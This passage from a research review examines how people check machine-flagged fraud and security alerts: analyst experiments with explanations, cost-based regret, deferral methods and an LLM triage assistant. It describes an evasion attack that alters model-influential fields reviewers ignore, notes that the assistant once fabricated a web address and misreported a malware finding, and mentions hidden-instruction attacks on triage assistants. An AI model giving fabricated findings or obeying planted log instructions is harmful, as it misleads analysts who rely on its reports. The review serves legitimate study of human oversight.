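For each field, $p$ is the change, $h$ is 1 if a reviewer checks the field and 0 if not, and $v$ is the field's importance to the model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative weights of $h$ and $v$, and $\gamma$ determines how the formula combines the fields into one distance.

For example, with both constants set to 1, a change to a field with an importance of 0.9 counts as 1.9 times its actual size if the field is checked and 0.1 times if it is unchecked. The attack is therefore more likely to change fields that influence the model but that reviewers tend to ignore.

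The main test used 1,000 German loan applications, with the rejected ones standing in for fraud. The researchers assumed reviewers would check 10 of the 20 fields, such as the purpose and size of the loan, and that applicants could not change four fields, such as age. They attacked an XGBoost model that had correctly flagged 82 bad applications in the test set. All three attacks eventually got all 82 accepted. The table shows the total number of checked fields that each attack changed.

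| Attack | Ordinary distance | Weighted distance | Weighted, with four fields fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

Weighting the distance cut the number of checked fields that the Boundary attack changed from about seven per application to fewer than three. It made much less difference to the other two attacks. ZOO changed fewer checked fields with the ordinary distance than Boundary did with the weighted one, so the choice of attack mattered more than the weighting.

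No human reviewer took part in this test. The list of checked fields was an assumption, and counting changes doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice them. In one example, changing only the status of the applicant's current account reversed the model's decision. Cartella and colleagues call such a change highly imperceptible, but a lender that checked the account against its own records might find it immediately.

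They also prepared 44 altered fraudulent transactions on a surrogate model and sent them to an unnamed production system. The system scored 35 of them lower than the originals and automatically accepted six, or 13.6%. With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 27%. The six accepted transactions bypassed human review, so their success doesn't show whether the changes would have fooled a person. The paper doesn't report what happened to the other 38.

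If such a transaction did reach an analyst, an attribution list might draw attention to the influential fields that reviewers usually ignore. But the attack alters those fields to lower the score, so a screen that lists only reasons for suspicion would omit them.

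## Experiments with fraud analysts

A list of attributions can describe a model faithfully without helping the person reading it. To test whether it helps, researchers have to compare people's decisions on similar cases with and without the list.

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy evaluated SHAP explanations of alerts mostly with students, although van Ipenburg worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues recruited three professional analysts who review purchases for an online merchant. Amarasinghe and colleagues then ran a more realistic experiment with the same three analysts.

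| Study | Participants | Cases | Share of frauds | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weerts and colleagues | 159, mostly students | Predictions about incomes and school grades | No fraud data | Accuracy, mental effort |
| Jesus and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | 1,300 online purchases | 50% | Accuracy, decision time |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | The same 3 analysts | 500 online purchases in each of seven conditions | 15% | Percent dollar regret, decision time |

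### Alerts judged by students

Participants in the 2019 study saw only cases that a random forest had classified as positive, and had to decide whether each classification was correct. The task resembles alert triage, but it used topics that students know something about.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether people in a census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw five facts about each person and the model's confidence score. Each student judged ten people twice, first without SHAP values and then with them. Accuracy was 59% without the explanations and 61% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, and ruled out a change of five percentage points or more in either direction. The students did not find the work easier with the explanations either,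 rating their mental effort at an average of 4.74 on a nine-point scale without them and 4.81 with them.

The second experiment had 57 participants, mainly graduate and doctoral students, who judged whether pupils would pass mathematics. It used 13 features, because there is little for an explanation to highlight with only five. Again there was no significant effect on accuracy, but the estimate is much less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the main effect runs from roughly halving the odds of a correct answer to more than doubling them, so the experiment can't rule out a useful benefit.

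The explanations did change what people thought about. For one pupil, SHAP gave weight to the number of absences. Only 2 of 20 participants without the explanation mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 11 of 29 who had seen it. A similar shift appeared in five of the 14 cases.

In the first experiment, students said they had relied mainly on the facts about the person and then on the confidence score. Weerts and colleagues found this worrying because such scores are often badly calibrated, meaning that a score of 80% doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right. Relying on the score is even more worrying in fraud review, because a fraudster who evades the detector has deliberately lowered it.

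### Real purchases, half of them fraudulent

The 2021 experiment used real purchases and the merchant's random-forest model. The researchers selected all the purchases from the review band so that half were frauds. The analysts could only accept or decline each purchase.

The analysts judged 200 purchases from the details alone, then 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they judged 300 with each of three explainers: LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter adds up how the prediction changes along the branches of each tree. Each explanation listed six features, shown in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

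| Shown to the analysts | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Genuine purchases declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

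The score made the analysts faster but cut their accuracy to about chance. The explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, though the analysts still did best with the details alone.

The study accepted a 10% risk of a false positive instead of the usual 5%. By this lenient standard, the fall in accuracy when the score appeared was statistically significant (p = 0.08), but the 2021 paper reports that the improvement from explanations over the score alone was not. However, Amarasinghe and colleagues later described the paper as attributing a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations.

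The explainers also gave the analysts different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their listed features, and SHAP and LIME shared 41%. One feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations. Jesus and colleagues suspect that this repetition is why the analysts liked LIME least.

### What a wrong decision costs

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, whether the analyst turns away a customer with a $10 order or lets a thief take a $1,000 laptop. Amarasinghe and colleagues replaced it with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the merchant loses through wrong decisions:

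$$\text{PDR} = \frac{(\beta + \delta\lambda)\sum_{i \in D} v_i + \alpha \sum_{i \in A} v_i}{(1 + \lambda)\sum_{i \in G} v_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of purchase $i$ in dollars, $D$ is the set of genuine purchases that the analyst declined, $A$ is the set of frauds that the analyst approved, and $G$ is the set of all genuine purchases. The researchers set the other values from data and from conversations with the analysts:

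- $\lambda = 3$ is the customer's expected future business, as a multiple of the current purchase.
- $\beta = 0.5$ is the chance that a wrong decline loses the sale, since some customers simply pay another way.
- $\delta = 0.1$ is the chance that it loses the customer for good.
- $\alpha = 3$ is the cost of approving a fraud, as a multiple of its value. (The paper gives it as −3 because it treats the cost as negative revenue.)

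A genuine $100 purchase is worth $400 to the merchant, $100 now and $300 later. Wrongly declining it costs $80, of which $50 is for the sale that may be lost and $30 is for the customer who may not return. Approving a $100 fraudulent purchase costs $300, which covers the refund, the lost goods, the card processor's charges, and the risk of attracting more fraud and incurring penalties. Declining a fraudulent purchase costs nothing.

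With these costs, if the chance of fraud is $p$, approving a $100 purchase costs $300p$ on average and declining it costs $80(1-p)$. To minimise the average cost, the analyst should decline whenever $p$ is above about 21%. An analyst maximising accuracy should decline only above 50%, and would therefore approve a purchase with a 40% chance of fraud even though declining it would cost less on average.

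### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

For the new experiment, the researchers kept the share of frauds at 15%, its actual level among the purchases the analysts review. Analysts could also escalate a case to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers assumed that the colleague always decides correctly but takes an extra 600 seconds.

The experiment also included two placebo conditions. In one, the explanation listed randomly picked features, and in the other it listed useless details, such as the seconds in the purchase time. If these worked as well as real explanations, any benefit would come from seeing an explanation rather than from its content.

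| Shown to the analysts | Regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds declined | Genuine purchases declined | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% |
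| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% |

The model's score cut the analysts' average decision time from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds and raised their accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, but regret did not change significantly. The analysts caught almost the same share of frauds with the score as without it. They were more accurate because they declined fewer genuine purchases, and declining a genuine purchase costs less than missing a fraud.

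In an example with 100 purchases of $100 each, 15 are frauds and the 85 genuine ones are worth $34,000 in possible revenue. At the error rates in the table, the score would prevent about six wrong declines, worth roughly $460 to the merchant, but missing two more frauds would cancel that gain.

Accuracy misleads here too, as it did in the earlier example with rarer fraud. Someone who approved all 100 purchases would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but the 15 frauds would cost $4,500, a regret of 13.2%. The analysts' regret was lower in every condition, so their work was worth something to the merchant. (The real purchases varied in value, so this comparison is approximate.)

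Much of the time saved depends on the assumption that each escalation takes 600 seconds. Under that assumption, the fall in the escalation rate from 5.9% to 2.2% cut the average time per case by about 22 seconds. The total saving was 28 seconds, so the analysts themselves worked only about 6 seconds faster per case. The score would save much less time for a merchant whose senior staff resolve escalated cases in two minutes.

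Explanations did not significantly improve regret, accuracy or escalations compared with the score alone. They slowed the analysts down by about 16 seconds with SHAP and 14 seconds with TreeInterpreter. Random explanations, with a regret of 9.0%, did about as well as real ones.

The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions without the score and 24% with it. Real explanations raised this share by more than ten further percentage points. The analysts rated the placebo explanations much lower for quality, but their decisions were not measurably worse with them. A bank that chose its screens by asking analysts which they preferred could therefore pay for explanations that don't reduce its losses.

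### Why the two studies disagree

In the 2021 study, analysts were most accurate without any help from the model, while in the later one, the score made them more accurate. The share of frauds in the samples explains some of this difference. In 2021, the analysts approved about 77% of the purchases they saw with a score, although half were frauds. They were probably following habits that suited their normal work, where most purchases in the review band are genuine, but those habits produce many errors in a balanced sample.

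The next table applies the 2021 error rates to a queue in which 15% of purchases are fraudulent. The last two columns are calculations, not measurements, and the regret column assumes that all purchases have the same value.

| Shown to the analysts in 2021 | Accuracy at 50% fraud | Accuracy at 15% fraud | Regret at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
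| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |

When fraud makes up 15% of cases, all three explanations lead to higher accuracy than the details alone, although the analysts have made exactly the same kinds of mistake. Regret is almost the same for SHAP, LIME and the details alone. The 2021 conclusion that analysts decide best without the model therefore depends heavily on the balanced sample and on using accuracy as the measure.

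Showing the score alone remains the worst condition on both measures, however, whereas in the later study it had the lowest regret. The same people reviewed purchases for the same merchant in both studies, so the difference must have another explanation. Each of the two conditions had only 200 purchases in 2021, so chance may account for much of the gap. In the second study, the analysts also had more practice with the experiment and could pass their hardest cases to a colleague.

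### How far the results reach

The three analysts were the only staff the merchant had available for this work. The researchers assigned purchases to conditions at random, which makes the sets of cases comparable, and their findings on speed held when they adjusted for differences between the analysts. But this adjustment can't show how other analysts would behave, especially across a large department.

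The analysts also all went through the conditions in the same order. They started with the details alone, then got the score, then the explanations, with SHAP first and the placebos last. They approved more purchases as they went on, from 71.7% with the details alone to 80.8% with the score, 83.1% with SHAP and about 86% in the two placebo conditions. Fatigue or growing familiarity could have caused some of this. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that SHAP may have looked slower than random explanations partly because, by the end, the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful lists.

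The order matters most for the share of frauds caught, which fell from 49.3% with the score alone to about 40% with real explanations. With only about 75 frauds in each condition, the fall amounts to seven or eight frauds and was not statistically significant. The content of the explanations is unlikely to be the cause, because the share was just as low or lower with the placebos.

The experiment may also have been too short for explanations to prove useful. The analysts received no feedback on their decisions, although they said feedback was an important part of learning at work. In interviews, they asked for explanations that showed how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. They also wanted the screen to use the explanation to make relevant information more prominent, instead of adding another list to read.

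Applying the results to banks requires care because the values in the regret formula describe a shop, which loses the goods in a fraud and hopes for future sales from an honest customer. A bank that delays a genuine transfer may lose very little. If wrongly stopping a $100 payment cost $10 instead of $80, the analyst should stop any payment with more than about a 3% chance of fraud. A bank would have to estimate its own costs to know whether a score or an explanation was worth its cost.

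Several researchers in both merchant studies worked at the software company Feedzai. The company presumably wanted explanations to help, so its involvement is no reason to doubt the disappointing results.

None of the three experiments included payments altered to deceive the model. The merchant's analysts reviewed ordinary past purchases and, at the real fraud rate, declined fewer than half of the frauds in every condition. An altered payment might be harder to recognise, because it resembles the customer's usual payments and has a low fraud score. It might be easier if the attacker changed a field in a way that the model handles badly but a person would find odd. Researchers could test this directly by mixing original and altered versions of the same frauds into the queue, with and without the score, and counting how many of each the analysts catch.

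### Spotting a decision that is wrong

An experiment on consumer credit comes closer to testing how people respond when a model is wrong. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested 8,860 British adults online for *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Each participant judged five invented credit applications, knowing that the lender had used an algorithm that could make mistakes. Participants earned money for correctly accepting or challenging its decisions.

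Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three wrongly rejected the applicant. In one, the algorithm had used false data, a debt-collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, it had rejected someone earning £180,000 solely because of a past debt-collection account. In the last, it had ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with others. Another showed only the features the algorithm had used, how important they were and whether they helped or hurt. A third combined elements of these two, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements with the simplest explanation and the change in percentage points with each of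 the others.

| Decision | Available data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Wrong: relied too much on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Wrong: ignored relevant features | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Average of all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

Details of how the algorithm worked slightly helped participants notice false data, unless they included the exact decision rule. They also made participants worse at noticing that the algorithm's reasoning was unsound. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who could see the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether it made sense. The researchers had not designed the experiment to test this idea, but it fits the finding that adding the decision rule to the combined explanation cut the share of participants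 who challenged the overreliance on one feature from 71% to 59%.

As with the fraud analysts, confidence did not track performance. Of the participants given the simplest explanation, 72% felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision. The figure was 4 to 6 percentage points higher in the other groups, even though they performed worse overall.

The errors of logic resemble a successful evasion, in which the detector applies its logic correctly and still reaches the wrong answer. An explanation that accurately shows why the score is low might persuade an analyst to approve the fraud. The comparison is limited because the participants were consumers, not trained analysts, and they were looking for wrong rejections, whereas evasion produces wrong approvals. Three of every five decisions were wrong, far more than an analyst would normally expect. The study also had no group without an explanation,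 so the results show how the explanations compare with one another but not whether any of them was better than no explanation.

### Choosing which cases people should see

It is also uncertain whether a person and a model decide better together than either does alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of earlier experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis covered 370 effects from 106 experiments, according to MIT Sloan, where Malone and Almaatouq teach. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone.

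The average includes different kinds of task. Human-AI combinations often fell short in making decisions but showed more promise in creating content. They also tended to work better where people alone outperformed the AI. Fraud review is a decision task, so the general result is reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how well a combination would work at a particular bank. An analyst made the decision in every condition of the merchant studies, so those studies don't show whether the model alone would have done better or worse on the same purchases.

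If people are better than the model only on some cases, a bank could try to send them those cases. The review band does this crudely, by sending people the cases with middling scores. Learning-to-defer methods instead use past decisions to predict whether a person or the model is more likely to be right about each case.

For example, suppose a bank uses the merchant's costs and an analyst has time to review one of two $100 payments. Payment A has a 50% chance of being fraudulent. The software would decline it, at an expected cost of $40, and the analyst's expected cost would be $35. Payment B has a 15% chance of being fraudulent. The software would approve it, at an expected cost of $45, but this analyst is good at recognising the type of fraud it might be, so the analyst's expected cost is $20. A system that sends analysts its most uncertain cases would send A, for a total expected cost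 of $80, while one that also predicts the analyst's errors would send B, for a total of $60.

Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a method for assigning cases across a team of analysts. They argue that earlier methods were impractical because they ignored the different costs of missed fraud and false alarms, required every analyst to judge every training case, and assumed that people had unlimited time. Their system, DeCCaF, needs only one analyst's decision per training case. It estimates how likely each analyst is to be wrong about a new case, then assigns all the cases to minimise the total expected cost without exceeding anyone's workload. In simulated fraud detection with teams of nine analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods.

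The nine analysts were also simulated. Researchers often simulate experts because having several real ones label a large dataset is expensive. *FiFAR* (2023), a public fraud dataset made for such research, uses simulated experts. Researchers can control the experts' accuracy, reliance on particular features and bias against a protected group. The dataset limits how many cases each expert can take and covers 300 test scenarios.

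Simulated analysts let researchers compare many teams, but they behave as their designers specify. The three real analysts changed how often they approved and escalated purchases when the screen changed, and they may have changed again as the experiment went on. A deferral system trained on their decisions from one month could therefore predict the next month's decisions poorly. If the system predicts an analyst's errors from the same features that an attacker has manipulated, it may also leave a fraudulent payment for the software to approve, even though the analyst would have recognised the fraud.

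## How security analysts handle machine-generated alerts

Security analysts, like fraud analysts, decide whether an alert needs action, but they usually have to gather more of the evidence themselves. The facts about one alert may be spread across half a dozen systems. Recent research examines whether software, lately language models, can collect these facts for analysts, and whether analysts notice the software's mistakes.

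### Where triage goes wrong

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers (SOCs). Most of these SOCs used a security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which collects alerts and logs in one place and raises an alarm when they match a rule. The analyst then checks, for example, whether the activity is still going on and what programs were running on the machine, and closes or escalates the alarm.

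The number of alerts alone can make it impossible for analysts to examine each one carefully. Nearly half the survey respondents received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some large companies with fewer than 20 analysts received over 100,000. If 20 analysts shared 100,000 alerts over an eight-hour shift, they would have less than six seconds for each alert.

Analysts also lack some facts they need because no log contains them. One team could not explain a large volume of unusual traffic until it learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. Another team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to a second company and eventually learned that the customer had just bought that company.

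Some false alarms keep recurring. One rule flags the words "drop table", which appear in a common attack on databases. A customer of one security operations center sold a product with that name, and every sale set off the alarm. The team couldn't switch the rule off because a real attack might contain the same words.

Time pressure can lead analysts to dismiss too many alerts or escalate too many. Some security operations centers judge staff by the number of tickets they close, which rewards quick dismissals. At firms that monitor other companies' networks, analysts may instead escalate too often because they are afraid of missing something.

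After enough false alarms, analysts may trust the next one less and respond more slowly or not at all, which is known as alert fatigue. Alahmadi and colleagues give the example of the US retailer Target, where intruders stole customers' card data in 2013. A new detection tool flagged the malware, and the security operations centre in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. They suggest that the staff in Minneapolis may have been sceptical of it. They found through interviews that false alarms wear analysts down, but they didn't measure whether analysts miss more attacks as false alarms increase.

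### What the 99% figure measures

The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement, of the share of alarms at their SOC that were false positives. One survey respondent reported one real threat per 100 alerts investigated, and another reported 50 legitimate alerts per 200.

The 99% figure, if accurate, is the share of alerts that were false, which is different from the false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that the detector flags. Because attacks are rare, as fraud is among payments, a detector can flag very few harmless events and still produce mostly false alarms. Neither figure measures how many attacks the detector missed.

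Alahmadi and colleagues attribute the alarms behind the estimate mainly to benign triggers, which are correct but harmless alerts, rather than to technical errors. Benign triggers also made up about half of the alerts at the Illinois research centre.

Two studies disagree about false positives, possibly because people define the term differently. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a major problem, but 14 of the 20 respondents in the later survey said their tools produced them frequently. Someone who doesn't count benign triggers as false positives will report fewer false positives, even though benign triggers take just as long to investigate.

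### Real analysts and real alarms

Few studies test how well professional analysts in security operations centers (SOCs) judge alerts. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reviewed 55 user studies and found only 14 that clearly limited participation to SOC staff. It also tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own SOC, using their normal tools, and had to explain each decision. They didn't know how many of the alarms were real.

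| Alarm | Real threat? | Correct decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | No | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' permitted traffic | No | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with a server that controls malware | Yes | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | No | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated packets on the wireless network | No | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | Yes | 10 | 4 |

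The analysts were correct in 60 of the 72 decisions, or 83%. Someone who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, the analysts were right in 19 of 24 decisions, wrongly dismissed the threat in four, and left one answer blank.

The explanations were much worse. By the counts in the table, only 23 of the correct decisions came with a valid explanation (the paper's summary gives 22). Moosmann and colleagues rejected explanations that only repeated the alarm's name or said a security program had flagged the file. They conclude that the analysts relied on intuition or experience, or could not put their reasoning into words. Some may instead have written too little because they had about five minutes per case.

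Analysts often complained of missing information. Nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the SOC's database of machines, but they had trouble finding it in time. The three best performers compared several log fields and checked them against the database. Analysts with long experience or high confidence did not reliably give better explanations.

The Windows case shows that even the correct answer can be debatable. The researchers scored the alarm as false because the traffic was a routine connectivity check, but a footnote calls it true because the machine should never have sent such traffic. If the footnote is right, the nine analysts who got credit for dismissing the alarm missed something worth investigating.

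### A language model that drafts the report

A program that finds existing evidence for analysts should help if they struggle to find it themselves. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes one, the Companion, at a large university's SOC. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts during 14 months of fieldwork and built the Companion around the routine they learned. They let other analysts use it for the last four months.

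For a typical alert, the Companion checks the suspicious outside address with services that track malicious sites. It searches the logs for the internal machine that contacted the address, then traces that machine to its owner. At each step, the language model uses the previous result to choose the next search. Finally, it drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It has read-only access to the SOC's systems, and the analyst makes the final decision.

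The study compared the Companion's drafts with the reports that analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. Six analysts took part, but three handled 100 of the tickets. They all had at least six months' experience and chose which tickets to give the Companion.

Analysts reused the draft's text in 98 of the 108 reports (91%), copying it word for word in 35 and using part of it in 63. They kept its verdict (67% of cases) and its recommendation (69%) less often. The next table, calculated from the paper's totals, shows how the verdicts changed.

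| Companion's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

The analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to a less serious one. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts they closed as benign came from a single rule, which flags connections through a tunnelling service. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but the Companion did not have that information. None of the SOCs in these studies is identified as a bank's, which could matter here because a bank would have less reason to assume that an unexplained tunnel was harmless.

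### What reuse does and doesn't show

Analysts tried the Companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks, when it reported its findings only as text. Use began to grow after the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had looked up. Over the last four weeks of the recorded period, analysts used it on 48% of the SOC's tickets, and one said they no longer worked tickets without it.

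How much time the Companion saved is less certain. Two of the main users closed tickets in a median of 9.9 and 7.6 minutes, and had estimated that the work took 10 to 20 and about 15 minutes by hand, respectively. The third took 20.6 minutes, having estimated 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30% to 50%, but nobody timed similar tickets without it. The recorded times include interruptions, so the actual saving may be larger. The analysts may also have picked tickets that suited the tool, which would make the saving look larger than it was.

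The study did not measure accuracy. The analysts' agreement is not an independent check, because they had read the draft before reaching their own verdict. In seven cases the Companion's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". The researchers considered one of these a clear error by the Companion and the other six matters of judgement. Banstola and colleagues also cite an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or introduced errors.

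The study also cannot rule out automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The Companion labeled 38 alerts benign, and the analysts agreed every time. It may have been right in all 38 cases, or the analysts may have stopped looking closely at alerts it had cleared. Any attack that the Companion mislabeled as benign would be in this group. Researchers could test the two explanations by having other analysts redo the tickets without the draft, or by adding known attacks that the Companion gets wrong.

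There are signs that the analysts checked the Companion's work. They changed a third of the verdicts, and on 12 tickets they found evidence that the Companion's searches had missed. One analyst asked where a web address came from and discovered that the Companion had invented it. But the analysts sent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and the transcripts can't show how carefully they read the rest. Banstola and colleagues add that the tool had no official approval and analysts used it at their own risk, which probably made them more careful. They might check less if management approved it.

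Screenshots make it easier to check facts but not reasoning. In the clear error, an alert linked to a known malware sample as background. The Companion looked up the sample and reported it as though it had been found on the university's machine. A genuine screenshot of the sample's page would still have supported this false conclusion.

An attacker might also try to cause such mistakes by hiding instructions in a log that a triage assistant reads. Researchers have shown that instructions hidden in text can mislead language models, but none of the studies in this section tested this attack on a triage assistant.

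### Experiments with known answers

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) used tasks with known answers to count how often bad advice misled people who were not security analysts. In one task, 34 participants from various fields each judged six emails, three of them phishing. In the other, 24 people with a computer science background each judged four samples of network traffic, two of them intrusions. Participants judged half the items alone and half with a language model they could question.

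| Task | Measure | Model alone | People alone | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Precision | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Phishing | Recall | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Intrusion | Precision | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Intrusion | Recall | 50% | 59% | 75% |

Participants missed 25% of intrusions with the model's help, compared with 41% without it. Everyone in the intrusion task worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, unlike in the phishing task, where the researchers varied the order. The small number of items is a more serious limit. The set contained two intrusions, so the model's 50% recall means it caught one and missed the other.

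The experiment also gives a rough measure of automation bias. In the intrusion task, participants corrected a wrong answer after good advice in 14 cases, ignored good advice in six, and gave up a right answer after bad advice in five. The benefit outweighed the harm mainly because the model was wrong only 13% of the time, or in about six of 48 sessions. If the five cases of harm came from those six sessions, nearly every error by the model misled a participant.

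Tariq and colleagues estimate that, in the phishing task, participants' odds of following the model's advice were almost five times as high when it answered definitively. They did not assign the wording at random, so the model may have sounded more certain about emails that were easier to judge. The result is still a reason for caution, because a language model can sound certain and be wrong.

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested a tool of the same name that suggests which information about an alert an analyst should look at, such as packet counts or the contents of the traffic, and leaves the verdict to the analyst. The tool learns what to suggest from records of past investigations. The researchers had no such records from real analysts, so they trained programs to investigate alerts and used records of those programs' investigations instead.

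With ContextBuddy's help, these simulated analysts classified alerts more accurately. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 2.5% on one dataset and 9% on another. But the researchers had programmed them to accept a suggestion only when it raised the classifier's confidence. Simulated analysts don't get tired or grow careless with a familiar tool, so the simulation provides little evidence of how fatigue or automation bias would affect human analysts.

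A separate test involved 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each judged four alerts with all the information available and four with only what ContextBuddy had selected. With the selected information, accuracy rose from 65% to 87%, or 11 more correct answers out of 52, and the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. Seven of the 11 came from one kind of alert, a harmless event that the underlying model tended to mistake for an attack and that nobody judged correctly when shown all the information.

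When participants could switch between the selection and the full information, accuracy fell back to 65%. Singh and colleagues always ran this version last, so the participants may have been tired. The extra data may also have confused them. Professional analysts might know better what to ignore, though those tested by Moosmann and colleagues also struggled to find the relevant facts.

### Showing confidence when errors have unequal costs

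A detector's confidence doesn't tell an analyst what to do unless the analyst also knows the cost of each kind of mistake. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing both together. If a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$ and a missed attack costs $C_{FN}$, the analyst should escalate any alert whose probability of being an attack is at least

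$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The same reasoning gave the 21% threshold for the online merchant. This method works only if the probabilities are realistic, so the proposed display first calibrates the scores.

Chowdhury and Tanvir used a simulation to compare three alert displays, with two detectors and a public dataset of network traffic. No analysts took part. The simulation assumed that people would escalate alerts scoring at least 50% if they saw only a label and at least 70% if they saw the raw confidence, and that people who saw the proposed display would follow its 9% threshold.

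| Detector | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Label only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Proposed | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Label only | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Raw confidence | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
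| Random forest | Proposed | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

These results show what happens when someone applies a different threshold to the scores, but not whether a display would lead an analyst to apply it. The claim that raw confidence makes matters worse holds only for logistic regression. With the random forest, the raw display had a slightly lower total cost than the label alone.

The proposed display also escalates alerts with a probability between 45% and 55%, as a precaution when the model is unsure. In this test the rule had no effect, because those alerts were already far above the 9% threshold.

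Chowdhury and Tanvir assign the same penalty to every false alarm, however many there are. The proposed display raised the number of false alarms by 50% with the random forest and 57% with logistic regression. In a SOC where analysts are already short of time, the extra alarms could delay the review of real attacks or make analysts more likely to dismiss them. The planned follow-up, with 25 graduate-level participants and 15 practitioners, would measure decision times and missed attacks under each display, which could show whether people follow the lower threshold.

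## Review capacity and legal duties in banks

The number of reviewers a bank employs largely determines whether a person looks at a suspicious payment. Regulators have fined firms that let alerts pile up, but the main laws on automated decisions don't limit how many alerts one person may handle.

### How much financial firms automate

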